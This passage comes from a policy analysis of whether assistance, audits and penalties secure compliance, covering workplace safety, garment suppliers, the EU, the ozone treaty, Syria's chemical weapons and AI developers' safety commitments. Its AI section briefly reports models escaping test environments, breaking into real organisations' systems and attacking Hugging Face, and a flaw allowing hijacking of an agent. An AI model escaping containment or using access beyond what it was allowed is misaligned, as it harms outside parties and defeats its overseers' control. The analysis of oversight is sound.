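At fixed sites, injuries fell by almost the same amount after inspections as after consultations. But non-musculoskeletal injuries fell 20.8 percent after inspections and 10.7 percent after consultations. Washington has no specific rule on the hazards that cause musculoskeletal disorders, so inspectors may pay less attention to them. Consultants can advise on any hazard an employer is worried about, which may be why they did relatively better once musculoskeletal injuries were included. Unlike an auditor, who has to check against a standard, a helper can also work on problems the standard leaves out.

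The results for mobile sites are much less reliable. Only 42 consultations at these sites qualified for the latest analysis, and the results vary widely from year to year. Of almost 18,000 eligible firms in 2022, 415 had only inspections, 89 had only consultations and 12 had both, which is too few to show whether the combination works better.

Regression to the mean could explain some of the fall at fixed sites, but probably not all of it. Many unscheduled inspections follow a complaint or a serious accident, so regression to the mean should produce a larger fall after them than after scheduled ones, but the five-year falls were similar, at 20.6 and 22.7 percent. There is no such comparison for consultations, because employers usually initiate them. Their good results at fixed sites may therefore be due as much to the kind of firm that asks for advice as to the advice itself. Foley notes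 that consultations range from a review of the whole safety programme to advice on one narrow issue, and don't always include a site visit.

### Two randomised comparisons

Ontario used both methods on firms with poor safety records. From 2004 to 2008, the province ranked firms by their workers' compensation claims. The worst 2 percent were due four inspections a year, and the next 8 percent could receive either advice from an industry safety association or up to two inspections, according to the Institute for Work & Health. *A randomised controlled study to evaluate the effectiveness of targeted occupational health* (Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues, 2012) used random assignment among manufacturers to test whether this targeting reduced injuries.

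The programme had no measurable effect. *Effectiveness of targeted OHS labour inspections* (Institute for Work & Health, 2012) notes that many untargeted firms had also been inspected recently. Ontario had doubled its inspectors from 200 to 400 in 2004, and they were making 90,000 inspections a year. The trial therefore shows little about firms that nobody visits, but it suggests that an extra visit of either kind may achieve little where visits are already common.

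In a trial of home-care services in Norway, researchers randomly assigned 96 municipalities to an inspection, a workshop or neither. In the first group, government inspectors worked through a checklist based on the law and ordered services to correct breaches or risk a fine. In the second, inspectors led a half-day workshop where managers and staff described problems at their own workplaces and received advice. The inspections also included some guidance, so they combined an audit with assistance.

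Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022), in *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*, asked managers whether they had taken or were planning measures to improve working conditions. In the inspection group, 35 of 36 said yes, compared with 28 of 36 in the workshop group and 42 of 52 in the control group. Only the inspection group differed significantly from the controls, with about six more managers saying yes than the 29 or so expected at the control group's rate. Managers and employee representatives rated the workshops and inspections about equally useful, which suggests that usefulness alone doesn't explain why inspections prompted more action.

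Inspectors found breaches in 28 of the 29 municipalities they visited, about seven in each on average, and issued orders in all 28. The trial has no similar count for the other two groups, so it compares managers' reports rather than their compliance. A manager who has just received an order also has a reason to report having a plan.

*Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority’s regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) found no significant effect of either method on the health of the 1,669 employees surveyed. Official records for 1,202 of them showed no significant effect on sick leave in the following 18 months. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because only 42 percent of employees had answered the first survey, about two thirds of those later dropped out, and the pandemic began during the study.

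### Help and checks together in garment factories

Clothing brands can stop buying from their suppliers, though they can't fine them. Nike began auditing its suppliers' working conditions in the 1990s after public criticism. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause examined Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Conditions at almost 80 percent of them stayed the same or became worse. That is disappointing for a programme that had run for years, but the study had no comparison group of unaudited factories, so conditions might have been worse without the audits.

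Locke and other colleagues then compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had similar audit scores. One paid more, gave workers more say in their jobs and controlled overtime better. Nike's staff had visited this factory more often and worked with its managers on production problems. Locke concluded that working with managers in this way could improve conditions where audits alone had not, partly because better planning reduces the last-minute rushes that lead to excessive overtime. However, Nike's staff may have preferred to visit the factory that was already better run.

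A larger study supports part of Locke's conclusion. Nike encouraged its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, in which teams of trained workers find and fix production problems. Greg Distelhorst, Jens Hainmueller and Locke (2017) followed more than 300 factories in eleven developing countries and found that adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in serious non-compliance on labour standards, mainly those for wages and working hours. Health and safety did not improve. Nike continued to audit the factories, so the assistance supplemented audits rather than replacing them. Suppliers that adopted the new methods may also have been more committed to Nike from the start.

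Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation, combines assistance with inspection. Its staff assess clothing factories against national law and international labour standards, help managers and workers correct the problems they find, and offer training. Buyers can read the assessments. In a 2016 evaluation that drew on surveys of about 15,000 workers and 2,000 managers in five countries, researchers at Tufts University linked the programme to less abusive treatment, higher pay and shorter hours. But the factories received all parts of the programme together, so most of these results don't show how much was due to the advice, the assessments or the buyers.

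Cambodia offers some evidence on how consequences affect compliance. In 2006 the programme there stopped naming factories that broke the law, and in 2014 it started again. The economist Raymond Robertson found that compliance improved after publication resumed, even though assessments and advice had been available throughout. Publication mostly raised L, the loss from a detected breach. But pressure on the whole industry was also growing then, after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people.

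That disaster also led to a randomised trial. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees did little in practice. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of North American brands, set up a programme to make its suppliers comply. The programme trained committee members and checked that the committees were doing their job, and suppliers knew that they could lose Alliance customers. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Laura Boudreau worked with the Alliance to randomly assign 84 factories to join the programme or wait.

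Factories in the programme complied better with the law on committees and became slightly safer, with no measurable loss of wages, jobs or productivity. The gains came mostly from factories that were already well managed. Poorly managed ones barely improved, despite receiving the same training and facing the same pressure. The trial was small, followed factories for only a few months and tested help and pressure together. Still, the difference between well and poorly managed factories suggests that a party needs some capacity before it can benefit from either.

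This seems to conflict with Stafford's finding that help works for smaller waste producers but not for the largest, but the firms probably lacked different things. A small garage that has misread a rule needs information, which an adviser can supply in an afternoon. If a factory's managers don't follow up on problems, the weakness is organisational, and a short training course won't fix it. The compliance model treats capacity as something a donor can buy for Company C, which is only partly true.

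There is a little more evidence that inspections and advice work well together. Schubert and colleagues cite an American study in which inspections combined with consultations were associated with a larger fall in workplace deaths than inspections alone. In two other studies they cite, inspections led managers to take more safety measures when a consultation followed. None of this shows that the combination is better value, since two visits cost more than one.

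### From ordinary firms to AI developers and states

Most of the firms in these studies gave up little by complying. Levine and his co-authors detected no loss of sales in California, and Boudreau found no loss of productivity in Bangladesh. The forgone advantage, g in the compliance model, was small, so modest help or a modest penalty could be enough to lead a firm to comply. Nike's suppliers were closer to Company B, because overtime limits could conflict with the deadlines they had to meet to keep their orders, and years of audits changed little. An AI developer whose security measures slow its research has the same problem on a much larger scale. None of the studies tests help or inspection on a party with that much to lose by complying.

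The largest waste producers gained little from the EPA's assistance. The EPA was mostly explaining existing rules, and a large company can pay its own lawyers to do that. AI developers are also rich, but even the richest can't simply buy everything that the strictest security requires, so they might gain more from assistance. Whether help supplies something a party lacks is therefore a better guide to its usefulness than the party's size.

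Average effects are also less useful for AI than for workplace safety. A 9 percent fall in injuries is worthwhile because each injury prevented is a gain, and researchers can detect it by comparing hundreds of firms. There are too few leading AI developers to measure an effect of that size. If the aim is to prevent even one theft of a dangerous model, lowering the risk by 9 percent would also leave most of the risk in place.

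Large organisations can improve in one place and not in another. Schubert and colleagues describe US research in which an inspection at one company site didn't necessarily make the company's other sites safer. In another study, companies caught breaking safety rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. A developer with data centres in several countries could respond similarly, so a good result at the site an auditor visits may be weak evidence of compliance at the others.

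The results are even harder to apply to states, because each of these firms answered to a government that could inspect and punish it, or to a customer that could take its orders elsewhere. Even the firms that received only advice knew that an inspector might come another day. The studies of assistance therefore measure its effect when enforcement is also possible, and they don't show what a government would achieve by helping a rival state that nobody has the power to inspect.

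## Treaties that combine help with penalties

No regulator has authority over states, so a treaty meant to combine help with penalties has to create both itself. Tallberg argues in *Paths to Compliance* (2002) that the two reinforce each other, because adding penalties to a treaty tends to make its existing help and dialogue more effective. His main evidence comes from the European Union, where breaches are common but seldom last.

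### The European Union's ladder

Tallberg describes a ladder of measures, each putting more pressure on a government than the last. The lowest step is prevention. EU funds pay part of the cost of adjusting to new rules, new members can get extra years, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes guidance on unclear rules. These measures match the three causes of breach that Chayes and Chayes identified.

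The Commission then monitors compliance. Its staff look for breaches themselves, but most suspected cases come from complaints by citizens, firms and other outsiders. Complaints require few of the Commission's resources and alert it to suspected breaches in places its officials never visit.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it first talks to the government informally, which clears up misunderstandings. It can then send a letter of formal notice, followed by a "reasoned opinion" that sets out the legal argument, and finally refer the case to the European Court of Justice. The court has ruled for the Commission in about 90 percent of such cases. Since 1993 the court has also been able to fine a state that ignores a judgment, after the Commission has repeated these steps.

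Tallberg counts 1,900 cases that the Commission closed in 1999. The last column below shows how many of the cases that reached each stage ended there.

| Stage at which the case closed | Cases | Share of cases that reached this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal notice | 763 | 40% |
| After formal notice | 593 | 52% |
| After reasoned opinion | 435 | 80% |
| After referral to the court | 40 | 37% |
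| After judgment | 46 | 67% |
| After second formal notice | 12 | 52% |
| After second reasoned opinion | 10 | 91% |
| After second referral | 1 | 100% |

About 94 percent of the cases closed before they reached the court. Similarly, only 11 percent of the 15,577 formal notices the Commission sent to the twelve older members between 1978 and 2000 led to a referral. From 1997 to 2000 it proposed daily fines of €6,000 to €264,000 in 21 cases. The court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

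These counts don't show how many breaches were corrected, since the Commission may have closed some cases because it was wrong or had settled for less than full compliance. They also don't separate the effect of help from the effect of threats. The change in 1993 is more informative. Until then, the Commission could respond to an ignored judgment only by suing again, and ignored judgments piled up. Once it could ask for fines, the backlog shrank, and France complied with a judgment that was eleven years old. The Commission also sped up its procedures and publicised breaches more in the 1990s, so fines may not explain all of the improvement.

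With a ladder, the Commission also doesn't have to know at the start whether a government is unable or unwilling to comply. Finland was the subject of 290 proceedings in 1996, largely because the self-governing Åland Islands had to pass some of the laws themselves. Once Finland found a way round this, the number fell to 44 in 1999. Spain, by contrast, refused to implement air pollution rules modelled on German practice because upgrading its own system would have been expensive. Governments with a problem like Finland's can leave the ladder once they solve it, so those still near the top are more likely to be unwilling.

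But this sorting is imperfect, because a state can reach the last stage of enforcement just by being slow. Italy had the highest share of cases referred to the court, at 20 percent, and for years its main difficulty was that parliament had to approve every measure while governments kept falling.

Later fines have not always worked as smoothly. In 2021 the court fined Poland €500,000 a day for continuing to run an open-cast coal mine at Turów after the court had ordered it to stop. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Few treaty bodies could do this, because few pay their members so much.

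The size of the penalty also matters and, as Downs argued, must be based on what the violator gains. When a state loses a case at the World Trade Organization and doesn't comply, the winner may raise its own tariffs by enough to offset its loss, whatever the violator gained. The EU lost a case over its ban on hormone-treated beef, accepted the higher tariffs and kept the ban.

### The ozone treaty

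The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers more help than most environmental treaties. Rich countries had to stop making and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the start of 1996, with small exceptions. Developing countries had until 2010.

Since 1991 the treaty's Multilateral Fund has also paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. Rich countries had contributed more than $4 billion by the mid-2020s, and the fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, its largest for any three-year period.

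The treaty also bars members from trading CFCs with countries that stay out, which gave both importers and exporters a reason to join. A member that breaks the rules can lose some of its treaty rights, including rights to trade in the controlled chemicals and to receive money from the fund.

An Implementation Committee of ten member states deals with breaches. It usually agrees an action plan with the country in breach. The plan sets a yearly limit on consumption of the chemical and may require steps such as import licences. While the country keeps to the plan, the other members treat it as though it were in good standing, and it can go on receiving help. If it falls behind, they can ask exporters to stop supplying it with the chemical. The committee only recommends these measures, and the full meeting of members decides.

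Russia strained this procedure in 1995, when it announced, together with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, that it couldn't meet the 1996 deadline and needed more time. The Soviet economy had collapsed, so the claim was plausible, but Russia was also a large producer with customers abroad. The other members supported international aid on condition that Russia reported properly and kept working with the committee, and they allowed it to export only to a few former Soviet states. The meeting adopted the decision over Russia's objection.

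Russia wasn't eligible for the Multilateral Fund, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility, another international fund, and from a group of governments that paid through the World Bank to close the factories. Production ended in late 2000, almost five years after the deadline. Tallberg says institutions associated with the treaty resolved the problem only once they threatened penalties. He quotes the political scientist David Victor, who concluded that the procedure worked best when it combined management with a credible threat. The case fits that view, but Russia received money and threats together and its industry was shrinking anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the threats contributed.

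### New CFC-11 after the phase-out

By 2010 the members were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly for insulating foam. China had been a large producer, and in 1999 the fund had promised it $150 million to close its CFC factories in stages. Judged by these reports, this was one of the most successful aid programmes in any treaty.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, since 2012. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, because leaks from old foam and refrigerators were unlikely to have increased so much so suddenly. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted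 Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them in ten provinces acknowledged using CFC-11. The companies said it was cheaper than the alternatives and made good foam.

The next year Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the rise. Emissions from eastern China had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest, because few stations were close enough to other possible sources. China inspected factories, seized illegal stocks and promised better monitoring. Two studies in 2021 found that global emissions had dropped sharply by 2019 and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

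The aid paid for the closure of known factories, as designed, and independent checks confirmed that they had closed. But it covered a one-time cost, while the price advantage of CFC-11 returned every time a foam maker bought chemicals. The aid therefore lowered k but left g in place for thousands of small firms. The checkers, like nuclear inspectors in Iraq, knew the declared sites, but the new production was elsewhere.

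The treaty's own data couldn't reveal this, because they consist of what governments report. Scientists discovered it by measuring the air for research, which didn't require China's permission. Without their measurements, the programme would still look like a complete success. But the discovery came about five years after the rise began, and the measurements identified only a region, not a factory.

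The treaty has still ended almost all production of the chemicals it first targeted, so the aid was not a failure. China's government did not necessarily cheat, either. It may have been unable to police a scattered industry, in which case the air measurements helped it find what its own inspectors had missed.

### Syria under Assad

The ozone treaty dealt mostly with governments that were willing to comply if someone shared the cost. Chemical disarmament in Syria tested whether inspection and assistance could work with a government that wanted to keep the weapons it had promised to give up.

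Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than a thousand people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Other countries did much of the work of removing and destroying them. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the most dangerous chemicals away, an American ship neutralised some at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

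The help removed most of the cost of disarming, but it couldn't compensate President Assad's government for giving up a weapon that it was using in a civil war. The government destroyed its declared stockpile but kept some undeclared chemical weapons. Since 2014, the OPCW has raised 26 issues about gaps and contradictions in the declaration. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), only seven had been resolved by May 2026, and the others involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

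The penalty for Syria was slow and weak. In 2020 OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. The organisation's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities and settle the open issues, but Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had lost these rights before, according to Newsday, but losing them was unlikely to make a government that was prepared to use sarin give it up. Stronger penalties needed the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia, Syria's ally, had a veto.

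The programme still made more than a thousand tonnes of chemical agents unavailable to anyone in Syria. In the compliance model, Assad's government resembled Company B in its handling of the weapons it wanted most and Company A in its handling of the rest, so the same commitment produced both deliberate concealment and real disarmament.

### Syria since December 2024

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government said it would cooperate. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reported that the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025 with a nine-point plan and a promise of support. The convention, the inspectorate and the hidden weapons were the same as before, but the government's incentives had changed because it had little use for the weapons and exposing them incriminated its enemies.

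Syria's new government also lacked the means to find and destroy the country's chemical weapons. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that a Syrian delegate listed secrecy, weak capacity, minefields and outside attacks on suspected sites among the problems his government had inherited. In the north, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that Syria had already reported to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Under Assad, most observers would have taken this for concealment. Now it could as easily be theft from a site without enough guards, though outsiders can't be sure.

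The OPCW began by assessing what Syria needed, from protective equipment and storage to trained staff, and sent the assessment to its council in November 2025. Britain had by then committed £2.8 million since Assad's fall, according to its *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The council also allowed Syria, in exceptional cases, to destroy remnants on site under verification, because moving them could be dangerous.

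In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. ABC Color's *ONU ve un avance "trascendental" el hallazgo de armas químicas* (2026) reported that some were of the type Assad's forces dropped in 2017. Syria amended its declaration in June. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. Defence24 points out that the bombs were empty, so their destruction is better evidence of cooperation than of how much nerve agent is left. In September Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that Israeli strikes had also stopped work at times, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*.

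In late November, the OPCW's director-general told member states that a team had identified more suspected equipment that month and that Syria had agreed to speed up the work, Syria's state news agency reported (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The next day, the agency published another Syrian appeal for support (Jeles, 2026, *Syria calls for support to eliminate remnants of ousted regime chemical weapons*).

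The two periods suggest that motive mattered more than the amount of help. Foreign governments gave Assad a lot of help, but his government still submitted a false declaration. The new government volunteered access before most of the help it needed had arrived. The comparison is imperfect because the new government also wants foreign recognition and investment, which Assad had largely lost.

### Which comes first

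The EU and the ozone treaty start with help and move on to penalties. In Syria in 2013, the threat came first, and without it the government might not have made a declaration that others could help with.

Offering help before penalties lets willing parties comply without a quarrel. It also takes away the excuse of those that were only pretending to be willing, because a government that has had money and extra years can't easily claim it lacked the means. The disadvantage is that problems take longer to correct. The Commission can be patient when a directive becomes law two years late, because the damage is limited, but a sarin bomb can kill people while the first consultations are still under way. Where a breach would do irreversible harm, inspections should start at the beginning, even if penalties wait until the party has had a chance to use the help.

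### What triggers a penalty

A penalty is more credible if nobody has to make a political decision to impose it. In the EU, a missed deadline leads almost automatically to a formal notice, and the Commission sends more than 800 of these notices a year. Member states can also take each other to court but hardly ever do; unlike the Commission, they have to fear retaliation. The OPCW's members had known about problems with Syria's declaration since 2014 but did not suspend its rights until 2021.

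A treaty can penalise a bad result or a missed step. Penalising bad results is simple, but it also punishes parties that tried and failed. Under an ozone action plan, for example, a country may introduce import licences and still be slightly over its limit, which is different from never introducing them. A missed step is good evidence of unwillingness only if the party was able to take it.

In Syria, a demand that had tested the government's good faith became a test of capacity after the government changed. When the OPCW's council told Assad's government to declare its weapons within 90 days, that government could largely have done so from its own files, so its failure was strong evidence of bad faith. The new government had to meet the same demand with missing records and over a hundred sites to search.

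The council seems to have recognised this. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would recover its rights only after completing every measure, and in late May 2026 it had completed none. Taha (2026) reports in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that the council still restored them on 9 July, citing a "change in circumstances". Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the proposal had 67 sponsors and passed by consensus. Restoring the rights rewarded effort that inspectors could see, but it also gave up a source of pressure while 19 issues were still open. It may lead another suspended state to expect leniency before it has completed its required measures.

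### Conditional assistance

Conditional assistance continues only while checks show that the recipient is completing agreed steps. The Multilateral Fund moved towards this approach in the late 1990s, when it shifted from paying for single factories to making multi-year agreements with whole countries. A typical agreement sets a limit for each year. The fund pays the next instalment after someone has verified that the country met the previous limit, and it can withhold a set amount for every tonne over the limit.

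Instalments limit what a donor can lose to a dishonest recipient. In the compliance model, Company B could pose as Company C and collect aid of 2 for a security system that costs 7. A donor that pays in four instalments of 0.5, and checks each quarter of the work before paying for the next, loses only 0.5 to Company B. Company C can still build the system, because each quarter costs 1.75 and the company can cover the other 1.25 from the 5 it can raise. Instalments don't work if the main expense is one large machine that the company has to buy at the start.

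The threat of losing aid can also act as a penalty. Tallberg cites a large study of environmental treaties, edited by Victor and two colleagues, which found that enforcement worked when members used it, "especially when the sanction has been to withdraw assistance". A donor can stop its own payments without anyone's permission, whereas trade sanctions need many governments to act together.

Withdrawing aid from a party that can't comply without it leaves it in breach. If a donor stops paying Company C because the work is late, the system stays half built. It makes more sense to cut off a recipient for refusing access or misreporting its spending than for falling behind, since even a poor party can give access and report its spending accurately.

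The fund's leverage also ends with the last payment, just as an inspector's ends when a party knows no visits are left. The fund could have withheld part of China's money for some years after the factories closed and released it if air measurements stayed clean. But China might not have accepted those terms, and withholding money would have punished the government for what small foam makers did.

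### Asking for help as evidence of a breach

A party that asks for help often has to admit that it is breaking the rules, or is about to. The ozone treaty lets a country report itself if it can't comply despite its best efforts. In 1995 the Implementation Committee treated Russia's request for more time as such a report. Russia hadn't meant it as one, and the procedure that followed restricted its exports.

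Whether a party reports its own breach depends on what it expects to happen if it stays silent. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of being found in breach and would lose 20 if it were. Its expected loss from staying silent is 4. If it asks for help worth 2 and still suffers the full loss of 20, its net loss is 18, which is 14 more than its expected loss from silence. It will ask only if the penalty after a voluntary report is below 6, a discount of more than 70 percent.

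When audits improve, a smaller reduction in the penalty is enough to persuade a company to come forward. If the chance of discovery rises to 50 percent, the expected penalty for staying silent is 10, and the company will come forward as long as the reduced penalty is below 12. So audits can increase the demand for help, and a body that offers generous terms for disclosure but conducts no inspections may hear from very few parties.

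Full immunity, on the other hand, is too lenient. Company B could report a breach and ask for help every year without ever being penalized. A treaty can prevent this by protecting only a first report, or only parties that carry out the repair they agreed to. It can also bar inspectors from using what a party told its helper, while letting them act on evidence found independently.

American aviation has used a version of this since 1976. Pilots report safety mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. If the aviation regulator learns of the mistake some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Pilots' mistakes are a much easier case than a state's hidden weapons, because most pilots want safe flights as much as the regulator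 does.

### Helper and judge

These rules are harder to apply when the same organisation both helps parties and judges their compliance, because parties will be less frank with it. The organisation's judgment may also suffer, since an official who has spent three years and several million dollars on a country's new licensing system will be reluctant to report that it doesn't work.

The OPCW has this problem in Syria, where its staff helped work out what the country needs and also judge whether its declaration is true. In November 2025, the director-general reminded the council that the convention gives different roles to the organisation's staff and to the state declaring the weapons. If inspectors wrote Syria's declaration for it, they would later be verifying their own work. Leaving most of the equipment and training to donor governments keeps assistance and verification further apart.

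Judging compliance also exposes the OPCW to criticism. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Russia's UN ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising its investigation and dragging out the Syrian case for over a decade. Russia had defended Assad throughout, so the accusation isn't surprising, but the OPCW can't ignore these disputes because it needs every member's cooperation to deliver help.

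One remedy is to give the roles to separate bodies. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission limits for richer countries, had a compliance committee with a facilitative branch and an enforcement branch, as Crossen mentions. The facilitative branch was there to give advice and early warnings. The enforcement branch ruled on whether countries had met their limits and kept proper accounts. It could bar a country from trading emission permits and deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next period's allowance for every tonne over the limit.

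In practice the enforcement branch was the more active of the two. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because of faults in its system for counting emissions, and Greece corrected them within about seven months. Several other countries went through similar proceedings. The facilitative branch received a complaint in 2006 about 15 countries that hadn't submitted a required report, but its members couldn't agree on what to do. Countries usually keep faulty accounts because they lack capacity, so the enforcement branch ended up prompting repairs that the facilitative branch might have been expected to help with. Keeping the branches separate at least meant that nobody judging Greece's system had advised Greece on it.

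The Kyoto Protocol had separate branches for assistance and enforcement, but they couldn't ensure that penalties were applied. Canada was far above its emissions limit when it announced in 2011 that it would leave the treaty, and it left before the enforcement branch could rule on the excess.

Separating help from judgment has drawbacks even when members stay. Each body needs its own experts, and the body that judges may miss a danger that the body that helps knows about. The EU instead lets the roles partly overlap. The Commission distributes funds, gives guidance and prosecutes, but the court, which gives no help, makes the final judgment.

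If helping and enforcing are separate roles, someone has to decide what information may pass between them. Helpers who told enforcers everything would lose their access, but a total ban on sharing could keep them silent about an imminent disaster. US workplace safety advisers have a workable rule. They refer an employer for enforcement only if it refuses to correct a serious hazard by an agreed date.

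## Assistance and audits for AI companies

AI companies have promised to test their models, protect them from theft and, in some cases, withhold a model if it is too dangerous. Testing and reporting mostly involve an implementation cost, k, while withholding a model mostly involves a forgone advantage, g. Technical help can reduce k but not g, so one company's promises may need different responses.

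### What makes each commitment costly

To test a model before release, a developer needs staff, computing time and someone to write up the results. A large company can easily afford this and has commercial reasons to describe what its models can do. A start-up with twenty employees may struggle to afford it.

Protecting model weights costs far more, and some of what the strictest security requires isn't for sale. Tight controls also slow researchers down, so the company gives up some advantage.

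Delaying a model costs a company almost nothing to implement, since it only has to refrain from releasing the model, so there is no implementation work for a helper to fund. But the company loses sales, and perhaps its lead, for as long as its rivals carry on. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, though it may take an auditor to establish whether it was too dangerous to sell.

A promise that is hard to keep can make other promises harder to keep too. If a company has promised to pause whenever its tests reveal a dangerous capability, it can avoid pausing by running a weak test. Testing is therefore an easy promise to keep only when nothing important depends on the result.

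### What companies disclosed

The best-known score card for these promises covers the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House starting in 2023. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. A company got a point if its own public documents through 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

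The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which customers want to know anyway. The average for model weight security was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. This is roughly what one would expect if companies mostly keep the promises that cost them little.

But the scores measure what companies disclose publicly, not what they do. The companies never promised to publish how they guard their weights, and a detailed account could help someone steal them. Some of the zeros may also mean little. Wang and colleagues point out that several signatories largely don't develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its flagship model at the time. The companies that scored above zero on weight security all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that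 then had six members. Those six averaged about 44 percent, which is still poor but much less alarming than 17 percent.

Other scores don't fit the cost explanation. Paying outsiders who report flaws is cheap for a large company, and the offer works only if people know about it, yet such schemes scored 34 percent on average and eight companies scored zero. Companies may worry less about the money than about what outsiders would find. The score card doesn't measure how companies treat promises to delay a model, because the White House commitments included no such promise.

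### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition nearly defines forgone advantage. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing, but one in a close race might lose its position. A grant or a team of engineers wouldn't have reduced that risk, but a rule that also bound Anthropic's competitors might have.

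One dropped pledge is weak evidence about a whole industry, and it doesn't mean that Anthropic will never pause. A company may still hold back a model that frightens its staff or could lead to legal action against it. The case also shows a limit of auditing companies against their own policies. Anthropic openly changed its promise instead of breaking it, so an auditor checking compliance with the new policy would have had no breach to report.

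### Tests that went wrong

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By November there had been dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

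The developers had nothing obvious to gain from these break-ins, and they were trying to keep their promise to test their models. That suggests a lack of capacity. A rich company can pay for a test environment and still lack people who know how to seal it, or a procedure for checking that it is sealed.

Haste could also explain the failures. Checking every connection before a test takes time, and a company that wants to release a model next month may decide not to do it. An auditor could look for evidence of this by asking whether anyone had requested more time or staff and been refused.

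California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported. If such lawsuits succeed, they will raise L, the loss from a detected breach, without any new audit law. They may also make developers more willing to accept help with testing.

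### The help that companies receive

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, the US government's testing institute, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company had every reason to fix the flaws once it knew about them, so this is a good example of how assistance can remove an obstacle for a willing company. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have responded as quickly if the fix had required postponing a launch.

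Britain's AI Security Institute provides free software for running evaluations, called Inspect, and free tools for isolating the models under test. These save each developer from building its own and make results easier to compare. The isolation tools would be useful to a company whose models had escaped during a test, although the company could still configure them wrongly.

The US government has promised broader support. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse and a voluntary federal review of advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order also directs the government to work with companies to harden their information systems and protect American intellectual property from theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*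 (2026). This help could do a lot to protect model weights if agencies share what they know about foreign attackers.

Developers can also get advice on writing and carrying out safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, advises developers on these policies and has published comparisons of them. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports, partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues found that the forum's members scored 74 percent on average, compared with 41 percent for the other companies.

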